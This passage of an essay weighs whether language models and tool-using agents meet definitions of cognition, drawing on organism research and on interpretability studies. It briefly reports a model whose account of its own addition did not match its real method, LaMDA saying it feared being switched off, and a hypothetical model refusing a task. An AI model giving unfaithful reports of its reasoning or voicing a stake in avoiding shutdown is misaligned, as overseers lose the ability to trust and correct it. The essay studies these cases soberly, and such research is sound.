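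All of this evidence comes from models of isolated networks. An experiment on living cells could give one group the drug and the harmless agent together, and another group the two at unrelated times. If the harmless agent then worked no better in the first group, the prediction would have failed for those cells. Repeated failures in networks that pass in simulation would be strong evidence against treating them as trainable.

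Levin's standard is comparative, so successful training alone would not meet it. A pigeon trainer can ignore the brain, but Biswas and colleagues relied mostly on a mechanistic model, finding their trainable genes by running the full equations for every assignment of roles. In a fair test, two teams would work on the same network, one using training schedules and the other looking for stable states and the signals that switch between them. The measure would be how many experiments each team needed to find a working treatment. If the second team consistently needed fewer, the gene network would belong with the thermos under Levin's rule.

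## Language models measured by these definitions

An experimenter who conditions a simulated gene network can list every substance in it, but it is harder to say what is part of a language model because people use "language model" to mean several things. Some of these meet more of the definitions than others.

### Weights, a conversation or an agent

The narrowest candidate is the trained *weights*, the numbers that determine how the network continues a piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion of them. They are stored in a file and do nothing until a computer runs them. A second candidate is one conversation, in which the computer repeatedly applies the weights to all the text so far and adds a word or part of a word. The widest candidate is an *agent*, a model combined with software that lets it run programs, search the web or keep notes.

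| What someone might judge | What experience changes | How long the change lasts | Effect on what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in its main training | The weights | Until further training | Little, since the developers supply the text |
| Weights after training | Nothing | – | None |
| One conversation | The text so far | Until the conversation ends | The user replies to what the model wrote |
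| Agent | The text, files and stored notes | As long as somebody keeps the files | Its tools alter files and return results |

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can use what he already knows but cannot form new memories. Leonard leaves himself notes and photographs, and engineers have given models similar aids.

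The best evidence of what the aided version can do comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR combines each model with a "scaffold" that supplies tools and manages the interaction, so the score measures the combination rather than the weights alone. It chooses the scaffold by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks.

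METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent should have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and agents usually finish several times faster. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, and agents do worse on messier ones. Even so, Barandiaran and Almendros's remark that models score far behind humans on tests of agents is now out of date for tasks like METR's.

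### Three kinds of learning

In its main training, a language model receives the start of a sentence, such as "Elephants don't play", and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the next word was "chess" and the model gave it a low probability, the training program slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. GPT-3's training covered about 300 billion words and parts of words.

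Training changes a model's behaviour through experience, but it may be closer to evolution than to learning. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, draw that comparison to answer critics who say that a model is "just a next-token predictor". By the same reasoning, they write, people would be "just next-child producers", because evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing. They also cite evidence that models develop their own optimisation procedures while learning to predict text. This is a good rebuttal, because a simple objective can produce a complicated system. But if training is like evolution, a model's knowledge at the start of a conversation resembles an inherited response, which does not count as learning by the individual.

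The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles runs into this difficulty in *Modes of Cognition*, where she calls behaviour cognitive if it involves sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly gave *E. coli* two sugars, lactose and then maltose. After several generations, the bacteria switched on their maltose genes as soon as they met lactose. Hayles classes this as adaptation rather than full cognition because the change was genetic. Yet she says that language models "clearly learn from their experiences", citing the language ability they acquire in training.

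She could defend the distinction because evolution selects among many bacteria, while training repeatedly corrects one network by its own errors, which is more like how a pupil learns. However, only the network in training would then count as learning. The flexible responses that Hayles also cites come from the finished model, whose weights no longer change, so no single system has yet shown all five abilities.

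During a conversation, a language model can improve from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. This is called *in-context learning*. Barandiaran and Almendros regard it as closer to instruction than to training, but an experimenter could test it with a method used on animals. Suppose one prompt contains a list in which the made-up word "dax" is usually followed by "red" and other words never are. In a second prompt, "red" is just as common after the other words as after "dax". A model that only repeats common words would answer "red" to "dax" equally often after both prompts, while one that had learned the relation would do so more often after the first. The second prompt serves as Rescorla's random control, which the pea experiment lacked. Current models would very probably pass this test.

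The change disappears when the conversation ends, but that does not disqualify it, since habituation in animals also wears off. A more interesting objection is that the memory lies outside the network. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that processing text leaves no trace in the model, except that its own output returns as input. (Computers usually store intermediate results to save time, but could recompute them from the text.) The slime mould's trail is also outside the cell, and Reid counts it as memory under a broad definition that also covers a transcript.

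Hayles writes that a model loses all memory of a session once it is over. That is true of a model without notes, but an agent can keep notes and reread them in a later session. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem may "only make sense if you know what you already tried". Notes help with such work, but Adams and Aizawa, who deny that a notebook is part of its owner's mind, would also deny that the notes are part of the agent's mind. A fair test of learning would compare an agent that has its own notes from an earlier task with a copy that has equally long notes about something else.

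### Nothing to keep alive

A language model fails the definitions based on life for a different reason. It has no metabolism and no internal conditions that it must keep within a certain range to survive. Lyon's biogenic approach therefore excludes it, however well it learns, but includes bacteria.

Xabier Barandiaran, who proposed a definition of cognition with Moreno in 2006, has since examined language models directly. He and Almendros set three conditions for being an autonomous agent:

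- **Individuality:** the system is the product of its own activity. A bacterium builds its own membrane, whereas a model does not make its weights or its computer.
- **Normativity:** the system generates its own goals or standards. A bacterium needs food whether or not anyone wants it to eat, whereas developers and users decide what counts as a good answer.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system starts and sustains its dealings with its surroundings. A model waits for a prompt.

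They conclude that a language model fails the first two and partly fails the third. An agent does better on the third because it can take many steps after a single instruction. One of their arguments about individuality is that a model's activity does not even affect the model directly. Agents weaken this argument because the notes they write affect what they do later, though writing notes is much less than building and repairing the system that reads them.

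Solé and colleagues offer a way to measure this difference. They define a viability function *V*, which is higher the further a system is from breaking down, and add it up over a period *T*. If π is the system's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, the expected total is

*J*(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ *V* d*t*]

and agency is |∂*J*/∂π|, the amount by which this total depends on the policy. To take a crude example, let *V* be 1 while a system is intact and 0 afterwards. If a bacterium that steers towards food survives for 20 of the next 24 hours on average, and one that tumbles at random survives for 5, choosing well is worth 15 hours. A chatbot whose server runs all day whether it writes sense or nonsense gains nothing. Solé and colleagues add that people can copy, pause or reset artificial systems without intrinsic loss to them.

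Over a longer period the chatbot's score would not be zero, because its answers would affect how long it stays in use: companies withdraw models that perform badly. But an owner will also throw away a thermostat that stops working, so this dependence cannot be enough for agency. The measure must also require the system to maintain itself. The formula does not require cells, so an AI agent that had to earn the money for its own computing, and shut down when the money ran out, could score highly.

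### Does tool use close the loop?

Van Duijn and colleagues' definition also requires a loop in which an organism's actions change what it senses next. A model that answers one question and stops has no such loop. An agent debugging a program runs it, reads the error message, edits a line and runs it again. The edit affects the next message, much as a bacterium's swimming affects the chemical concentration its receptors detect.

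This feedback helps an agent complete longer tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that carries out a cake recipe with 98% accuracy but puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete a 34-step task about half the time. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 99%, and it can complete a 69-step task about as often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

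An experimenter could test whether an agent uses the feedback by giving it error messages recorded from another agent's attempt. If it finished the task just as often, it would have been following a plan and ignoring the results.

Hayles instead says that language models sense "conceptual environments", the representations they have built from their training texts. But a system does not sense a representation merely by having one. The prompt and tool results are better candidates for what a model senses, because they come from outside the model and can differ from what it predicts.

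The lack of physical movement seems a minor objection to calling this loop sensorimotor, since editing a file changes the agent's surroundings and models can also control robots. The fact that somebody else starts the loop is not decisive either, because a dog that fetches a stick on command still coordinates what it sees with how it runs.

The objection that the agent's abilities do not depend on being used is harder to answer. Schlicht discusses a proposal that a robot could be a "sensorimotor agent" without a biological foundation, provided that it develops and maintains a network of "precarious" habits of sensing and acting. Such habits would break down unless the robot's own activity kept them going. A model's weights, however, are the same after a year in storage. Tool use lets the agent's actions affect what it senses next, but the agent does not need this activity to remain what it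 is.

### Does the meaning come from human text?

Adams and Aizawa's condition asks only for representations whose meaning does not depend on an interpreter, whether or not the system is alive.

There is good evidence that language models have something like representations. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave one of the company's models a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", they found internal activity corresponding to Texas, a word that was not in the prompt. When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the activity evidently contributed to the answer.

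Scholars disagree about whether that pattern means Texas without human help. Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT can organise words about mothers, mice or forests only in the way that people left in their writing. Emily Bender and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2021, arguing that a model's text has only the meaning that readers project onto it. Hayles replies that words also get meaning from their relations to other words, or there would be no dictionaries. That reply isn't enough, because a dictionary mostly helps people who already know what some of its words refer to.

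A better reply distinguishes between getting meaning from other people and needing them to interpret it. Someone who has never left Norway may have learned everything she knows about Texas from books, but her ideas no longer need anyone to interpret them, unlike the word "exit" above a door. Adams and Aizawa's condition concerns the need for an interpreter, so learning from human text does not show that a model fails the condition.

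An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues also makes the first kind of borrowing less important. They trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, including randomly generated games. They could work out the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. When they altered this activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal in that position. The lists contained no descriptions of the board, so the model had not learned about it from one.

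A sceptic can still ask whether the internal board represents discs or is merely a pattern useful for predicting moves. One answer is that training selected the pattern because it tracks the board. But Barandiaran and Moreno reject a similar argument, that natural selection gives a bacterium's chemical tags their meaning. Schlicht notes that philosophers even dispute whether unborrowed meaning exists. Whether language models meet the condition will remain unclear until its defenders explain how a brain state gets its meaning in a way that training could not reproduce.

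### The verdicts

The table applies the six definitions from the comparison of organisms, along with Hayles's criteria, to a conversation and an agent. It leaves out the weights, because a file that nobody is running fails all of them. Hayles states that language models meet a modified version of her criteria, and Barandiaran's work with Almendros supports the verdict on self-preserving activity, but the other verdicts are inferences.

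| Proposal | One conversation | Agent with tools and notes | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon's biogenic toolkit | No | No | Neither is alive |
| Sensorimotor coordination in a self-maintaining body | No | No | The agent has the loop but not the body |
| Decoupled activity that preserves itself | No | No | Neither builds or maintains itself |
| Representations with unborrowed meaning | Disputed | Disputed | Whether training can give an internal state its meaning |
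| Buckner's cluster | Probably | Probably | Good use of concepts and context, but less evidence of combining senses |
| Šekrst's four criteria | No | Unclear | Whether managing computing resources counts as self-regulation |
| Hayles's criteria | Yes | Yes | Whether text counts as an environment |

The order is almost the reverse of the one for *E. coli*, which clearly passes the first two definitions and fails Buckner's cluster. Lyon's approach excludes language models even though they talk like people, but this can't be due to a bias towards humans, because the approach includes organisms that are nothing like people.

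Hussain and colleagues do not answer this kind of exclusion. The second claim they criticise is that a model is "just a machine", which in its strongest form makes cognition human by definition. They call that view logically valid but unproductively restrictive, because researchers gained a great deal by extending psychological concepts from people to animals. They cite Lyon in support of extending the concept of cognition to other information-processing systems, but her approach does not extend to software. They also exempt from their criticism anyone who says what models lack and why it matters, as Barandiaran and Almendros do.

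### Must a cognitive system be alive?

Lyon's case for requiring life is partly historical, but a process can occur outside the setting in which it evolved. Digestion evolved to feed animals, yet a factory vat of enzymes can break starch into sugar in much the same way. Someone who objected that the vat isn't digesting, because nothing gets fed, would be disagreeing about how to use the word "digestion", not about the chemistry.

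The argument from purpose, which Barandiaran and Moreno took partly from Jonas, gives a reason to require that a cognitive system have something at stake in what it does. A language model that gives the wrong capital has failed by its user's standard but has not harmed itself. The argument does not show that the system must be made of cells, and Schlicht's example of a robot with precarious habits suggests how an artificial system might meet the requirement. There is also a reason to doubt the requirement, since a person can work out the capital of an imaginary country without having any stake in getting it right.

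Barandiaran and Almendros accept that it is difficult to deny agency to systems like ChatGPT if thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations. Their negative verdict comes from theories that tie the mind to a living, acting body. They also think that treating models as stupid machines overlooks what the models can do and the risks they pose. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful activity without having purposes of its own.

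Hayles tries to remove the obstacle by widening the definition of life. She adopts the astrobiologist Sara Walker's proposal that life includes every object that only evolution and selection can produce. Language models qualify because humans evolved and then made them. Teaspoons qualify for the same reason, so a model that is alive only in this sense still has none of the needs that led Lyon and others to connect cognition with life.

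Palminteri and Wu (2026) suggest a more promising approach in *Beyond computational equivalence*. They argue that researchers should infer a hidden process when it best explains a system's behaviour, without first requiring proof that the system performs the same computations as a human. Their subject is consciousness, but they state this principle for cognitive processes in general. How much behavioural evidence researchers need depends on how likely the process was to begin with. Palminteri and Wu think language models deserve a low starting probability of consciousness because the models are physically so different from any known conscious being.

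Suppose that 90% of systems with some cognitive process pass a test, and 30% of those without it also pass. By Bayes' theorem, if the probability that a system has the process is 50% before the test, a pass raises it to 75%. If the probability starts at 10%, a pass raises it to only 25%, though passing further independent tests could raise it more. Whether the system is alive might reasonably affect the starting probability, because every uncontroversial case of cognition so far is a living thing.

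Palminteri and Wu believe current models are very likely not conscious, partly because the models lack continuity between conversations and cannot combine several senses. Models that store notes between conversations and handle images could weaken both points, so on this approach the evidence can change as developers add new capabilities.

Making life part of the definition of cognition sets the starting probability that any non-living system is cognitive at zero, and no test result can raise it. A defender of the definition can accept this as a decision about how to use the word. But then a language model is not cognitive simply because it is not alive, which almost nobody disputes, and calling it non-cognitive adds no information about what it can do.

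## Rules of evidence for attributing cognition to AI

Anyone who does not exclude software from cognition by definition must still decide what would count as evidence of it. Tests designed for people rely on assumptions about people, such as that a volunteer who fails a memory test understood the instructions. Nobody knows in advance which of these assumptions hold for a language model. Several authors have proposed rules for judging AI systems without taking humans as the standard. These rules can be checked against research on bees, plants and slime moulds, because researchers there have faced many of the same problems.

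### Failures that prove little

Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Computational Linguistics, March 2026) relies on a distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard on some task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student might perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers often use this distinction to discount a language model's successes but rarely to question its failures. They call the neglected error *auxiliary oversight*, where a failed test is treated as proof that the system lacks a capacity when some incidental demand of the test caused the failure.

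An experimenter can test a model's grammar by showing it the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking which is better, or by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that models often did better on the second test. A model may therefore follow a grammatical rule and still be bad at answering questions about it, much as a small child says "has" in the right places but cannot explain why.

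Unequal test conditions can have a similar effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

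A model may also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Many models can solve a problem if they write out intermediate steps, but not if they have to answer at once. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that repeats an internal computation instead of writing the steps in words. They asked it to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, and needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". With the question and weights unchanged, the model scored "jars" higher after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" higher after more. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to question the assumption that language models must reason in natural language, and this model is a counterexample to it.

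The pea replication shows the same problem in an organism. The seedlings barely grew towards the light, so the experiment could not show whether they had linked it to the fan. It also shows how people can misuse the rule. A defender can blame almost any failure on some side demand afterwards, so a claim of hidden competence may be impossible to refute. Whoever blames a side demand should therefore test it separately, as Lampinen did by changing the prompt and showing that the scores rose. Gagliano and colleagues did no such test for the peas.

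A dispute about letter puzzles needs the same treatment. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at several kinds of new analogy puzzle, including ones like this. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting places, which the models of the time did badly without a program. If counting was the only obstacle, a model that can run such a program should solve the shuffled puzzles.

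### How a language model added 36 and 59

The second bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the denial of a competence because its mechanism differs from the human one. In their example, a model that had a general method for addition would be competent at it even if no person adds that way. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not be, because it could not work out sums missing from the table.

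That example is hypothetical, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how a real model, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds numbers. They built a substitute for parts of the model from "features", which are easier to interpret than its artificial neurons. One feature might respond to numbers ending in 6, for example. The researchers traced how the features affected each other and the answer, then checked the main results by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

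Given 36 + 59, the model worked along two routes at once:

- **Rough size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The two results together give 95. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model chose the number with the right last digit that was closest to the rough estimate. (The real model combines many features.) Of 85, 95 and 105, 95 is closest to the estimate of 92. This method works whenever the estimate is wrong by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would be wrong by 6, and the method would produce 85. The method doesn't need to carry anything from the units to the tens, because the rough estimate already supplies the tens.

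Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer to this new version of the question and found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to the model's training. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights that improved its answers, so its explanation need not match its method.

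The last-digit route is a small table, so the model falls somewhere between Millière and Rathkopf's two cases. But this table needs only 100 entries, while a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000. People who can add also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, so using a small table does not by itself show that the model cannot add.

The model also uses the table outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The same feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at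 minute 45. The model had evidently not just memorised "36 + 59 = 95". These examples don't show that it could add numbers of any length, as a person with pencil and paper can.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a related method in which a model solves several smaller problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it works out the remainders of the sum after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so this method also finds that digit without working through the sum from right to left.

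### The addition circuit and the bee network

Like the four-neuron network for counting dots, the addition circuit produces numerical answers from simple parts, but the evidence for it is considerably better. Vasas and Chittka designed their network by hand, and it shows what could work in a bee. Lindsey and colleagues found their circuit in a trained model and changed the model's answer by interfering with the circuit. Nobody can yet do this for counting in bees because almost nothing is known about how invertebrate brains carry out numerical tasks, according to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*.

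The two circuits also do different jobs. The bee network has to determine how many items are on a card, whereas the language model receives numbers already written as digits. The model can add them without counting anything, so its success at addition is not evidence that it would count dots well.

The bee experiments suggest testing whether a response follows number when other cues change. The evidence here favours the model by that standard, because the same feature contributed to its answers in a citation and an arithmetic exercise, which look nothing alike. Someone who accepts that a bee can count with a few neurons has no good reason to deny that the model is adding just because its method is unfamiliar.

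A general and reliable method is still not enough for cognition, since running water has one too. Millière and Rathkopf's rule protects claims about particular competences, such as adding, but it doesn't identify which competences are cognitive. They also ask researchers to leave physical implementation out of their definitions, since otherwise a silicon computer would be ruled out whatever it could do. Lyon would not accept this, because she thinks cognition must serve an organism's survival. A description of the addition circuit cannot answer her objection, which is about what the process is for.

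Looking inside a model can also mislead researchers. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a recognisable pattern in a network that contributes little to what the network does. Researchers who expect human concepts may then find them everywhere. Changing the pattern and checking whether the answer changes, as with the journal's date, is a good safeguard.

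### Which psychological words to use

Another rule is to be careful with psychological vocabulary. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) see little danger in applying words such as "memory" and "learning" to machines, but they worry more about "rich" psychological terms, which include "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind". These terms have complicated histories in the study of humans and animals, and some also affect how people think a system should be treated. A reader who learns that a program has "intrinsic motivation" may wrongly infer that it has desires, or even moral responsibility.

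Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others. In a typical test, a girl puts chocolate in a box and leaves, and someone moves it to a drawer. A child who understands that the girl has a false belief will expect her to look in the box. But a child could also give the same answer by following the rule that people look where they last saw something. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether chimpanzees understand what others believe or follow rules like this one.

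In 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network called ToMnet on the behaviour of simulated agents moving around a grid, and it passed a version of the false-belief test. Shevlin and Halina say psychologists would credit it with predicting behaviour rather than attributing beliefs. Shevlin and Halina consider the result valuable because it shows that predicting behaviour is enough to pass. An experiment on chimpanzees could not easily show this, because nobody knows everything a chimpanzee has learned. The nine-neuron network similarly showed that the original bee tests can be passed without registering number.

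However, the organism cases suggest that words like "learning" need more care than Shevlin and Halina think. They say there is little reason to quibble over its use for machines, but biologists have argued for years over whether peas learn and whether salt in a slime mould is a memory. Such words are safe only when the writer says what they mean, for instance by naming the experimental control the system has passed.

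Shevlin and Halina also recommend inventing new terms where the old ones fit badly. Núñez, for example, called bees' sense of quantity "quantical" to distinguish it from exact number. A new term helps if it leads to a test, such as whether a bee that has learned "three" treats four as a mistake. The addition circuit would also benefit from a new term, since "mental arithmetic" suggests the method given in the model's explanation, which is not the one it used.

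### Copied signs of a mind

Language models, unlike bees and plants, can describe feelings convincingly whether or not they feel anything, because they are trained on human writing. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the "gaming problem" in an essay for the magazine Aeon, which York University's news site YFile (2023) also carried. They start with LaMDA, a Google language model that told the engineer Blake Lemoine it was afraid of being switched off. Lemoine concluded that it was *sentient*, or capable of feeling. Such a statement from a person is evidence of fear, but LaMDA could have imitated the many human descriptions of fear in its training text. Andrews and Birch stress that a model can do this without intending to deceive.

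An AI's statement that it is afraid is evidence of sentience only if sentient systems are more likely to make it than non-sentient ones. If training on human text makes both equally likely to say this, the statement is not evidence of sentience.

The same thing can happen without words. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard, but only because its designers programmed it to turn pressure into human expressions of pain. Andrews and Birch object to relying on signs produced by imitation, but they don't object to silicon as such. If a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain protected an injury as the animal does, they would take the possibility of pain seriously, because its behaviour would have the same kind of cause as the animal's.

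Imitation is not a plausible explanation when a crab shows many signs of pain, because crabs have not learned from human writing which behaviour people find persuasive. The closest animal parallel to a language model is probably Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to tap out the answers to sums. Hans was responding to small, unintended movements by his questioners, and he failed when they did not know the answer. Keeping the questioner ignorant is not a sufficient control with a language model, because its training data already contains the human cues.

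Andrews and Birch are writing about sentience, but imitation is a smaller problem for some claims about cognition. A system can copy the words of a frightened person without being afraid, but if nobody has written down the answer to a sum, it must work out the answer or guess. Imitation is a greater problem when a researcher relies on the system's description of its own thinking. For example, the model's account of carrying the 1 is common in human text but did not describe how the model added.

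### Tests that imitation cannot easily pass

The simplest precaution is to use new tasks. An experimenter can write puzzles after a model's training has finished, keep them private, and make sure they differ from old ones in more than wording. The shuffled alphabet was an attempt at this, though it also introduced a new demand. Privacy matters because publishing a test can spoil it. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that refuses to write an advertisement for soldering irons because it wants to discuss its own misery. They point out that even this reply would prove little now, because later models may train on the essay in which they describe it.

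Controlling the training data takes more work but provides stronger evidence. Li and colleagues did this by training their Othello model only on lists of moves. Researchers could train a model on text without any explanations of how to add, then ask it how it added. If its answer described roughly estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately, that account could not have come from the training text. Removing these explanations from a very large model's training data would be difficult because people explain arithmetic in so many places, but a small model might be enough.

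Internal evidence can help check a model's reports about itself. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) describes a proposal by Perez and Long to train models on questions about themselves that researchers can already answer, in the hope that the models would then also accurately answer questions whose answers nobody can check. The paper also cites evidence from Binder and colleagues that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour that did not come from the training data. The addition example shows that such knowledge can have large gaps, so accurate answers about one process would not guarantee accurate answers about another.

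It is harder to know what to look for inside a system when testing for sentience than when testing for a cognitive ability such as addition, where researchers can work out from the task what the internal process has to achieve. Andrews and Birch want markers of sentience in a system's architecture that imitation could not produce, but they say current theories of consciousness rely too heavily on evidence from humans to identify such markers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch said he would not claim to have the solution.

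### A position in a space instead of a verdict

Solé and colleagues place systems in three "cognition spaces", each with three axes, and look at which regions are crowded and which are empty. They suggest doing this instead of asking whether or not a system is cognitive.

| Space | Axes | Some of its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Basal cognition | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, laboratory-grown organ tissue |
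| Neural cognition | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | Insect colonies, people, robots |
| People paired with AI | Complexity of the AI, human control through feedback, depth of exchange | Users of early chatbots, users of language models |

In the first space, spatial complexity is how cells are organised, and developmental complexity is how much growth contributes to the result. In the second, agency is how much a system's continued existence depends on its own actions. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low. Placing a chatbot there describes it better than labelling it "cognitive" or "not cognitive", and shows why definitions based on life and those based on problem-solving lead to opposite conclusions.

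The approach also handles some shared achievements well. Solé and colleagues count a slime mould in a maze as a hybrid system, because the experimenter's walls help determine the route. By the same reasoning, the people who designed an AI agent's tools deserve some of the credit for its work.

The main objection is that the axes are not measured quantities. Solé and colleagues acknowledge that they position systems relative to each other and that the space "is not metric". This matters because they attach significance to the empty regions. If three systems are ranked by agency, an author could plot them at 1, 2 and 3 or at 1, 2 and 9. Both plots preserve the order, but only the second shows a wide gap. The objection therefore undermines claims about the size of a gap, but not necessarily claims that depend only on order, such as the claim that no existing robot has as much agency as a bacterium.

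The main text lists human control through feedback as one axis of the third space, but the diagram's caption lists human cognitive complexity instead. A highly intelligent person can have little control over an exchange with a chatbot, so the position of some human-chatbot pairs would depend heavily on which axis is used.

The spaces are also less useful than they seem for comparing a slime mould with a language model, because Solé and colleagues discuss the two mainly in different spaces. Narrower quantities would be easier to compare, such as how many examples a system needs to learn a rule, or how long it retains a signal after the signal stops. Two laboratories could measure these quantities and get the same result, although they would not add up to a single amount of cognition.

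### Where the comparison with organisms breaks down

Software is in some ways much easier to study than an organism. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record all its internal activity and change any part of it. They can also reset the model after every trial, so they can give the same model both the paired prompt and the random control without individual differences confusing the result. A bee that has learned to choose three dots cannot go back to being untrained, so experimenters have to compare it with other bees. Two laboratories can also run identical copies of a model, whereas Markel had to use a different variety of pea.

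Shevlin and Halina warn that seeing how a machine produces an answer does not show which psychological term applies to it, because researchers still disagree about the processes behind perception or theory of mind in humans.

AI models are easy to test repeatedly, but this can also mislead researchers. A thousand runs of one model are more like a thousand trials with one bee than trials with a thousand bees. They can show precisely what that model does, but not whether other models do the same.

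Testing models from several companies only partly solves this, because most of them learned from much of the same human writing. Andrews and Birch hope to discover what sentience requires by comparing animals that may have evolved it separately, such as octopuses, insects and vertebrates. A feature that kept appearing in separate lineages would probably be important, but five language models may share a feature because they all learned it from the same text.

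Models also change much faster than species. Shevlin and Halina wrote in 2019 that learning from a single example was extremely hard for artificial systems, but a language model can now pick up a made-up word from one use in a prompt. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku from public use on 19 February 2026, less than eleven months after the addition study appeared. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its old models but acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for comparative studies.

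Researchers can still check Chittka and Geiger's 1990s experiment on landmarks by repeating it with honeybees, but they would need Anthropic's help to repeat the addition study on the same model. They could look for the two routes in another model instead, but that model might add by a different method. Researchers can reduce the problem by using models whose weights anyone can download and keep, and by publishing a procedure that generates fresh test items for each new model.
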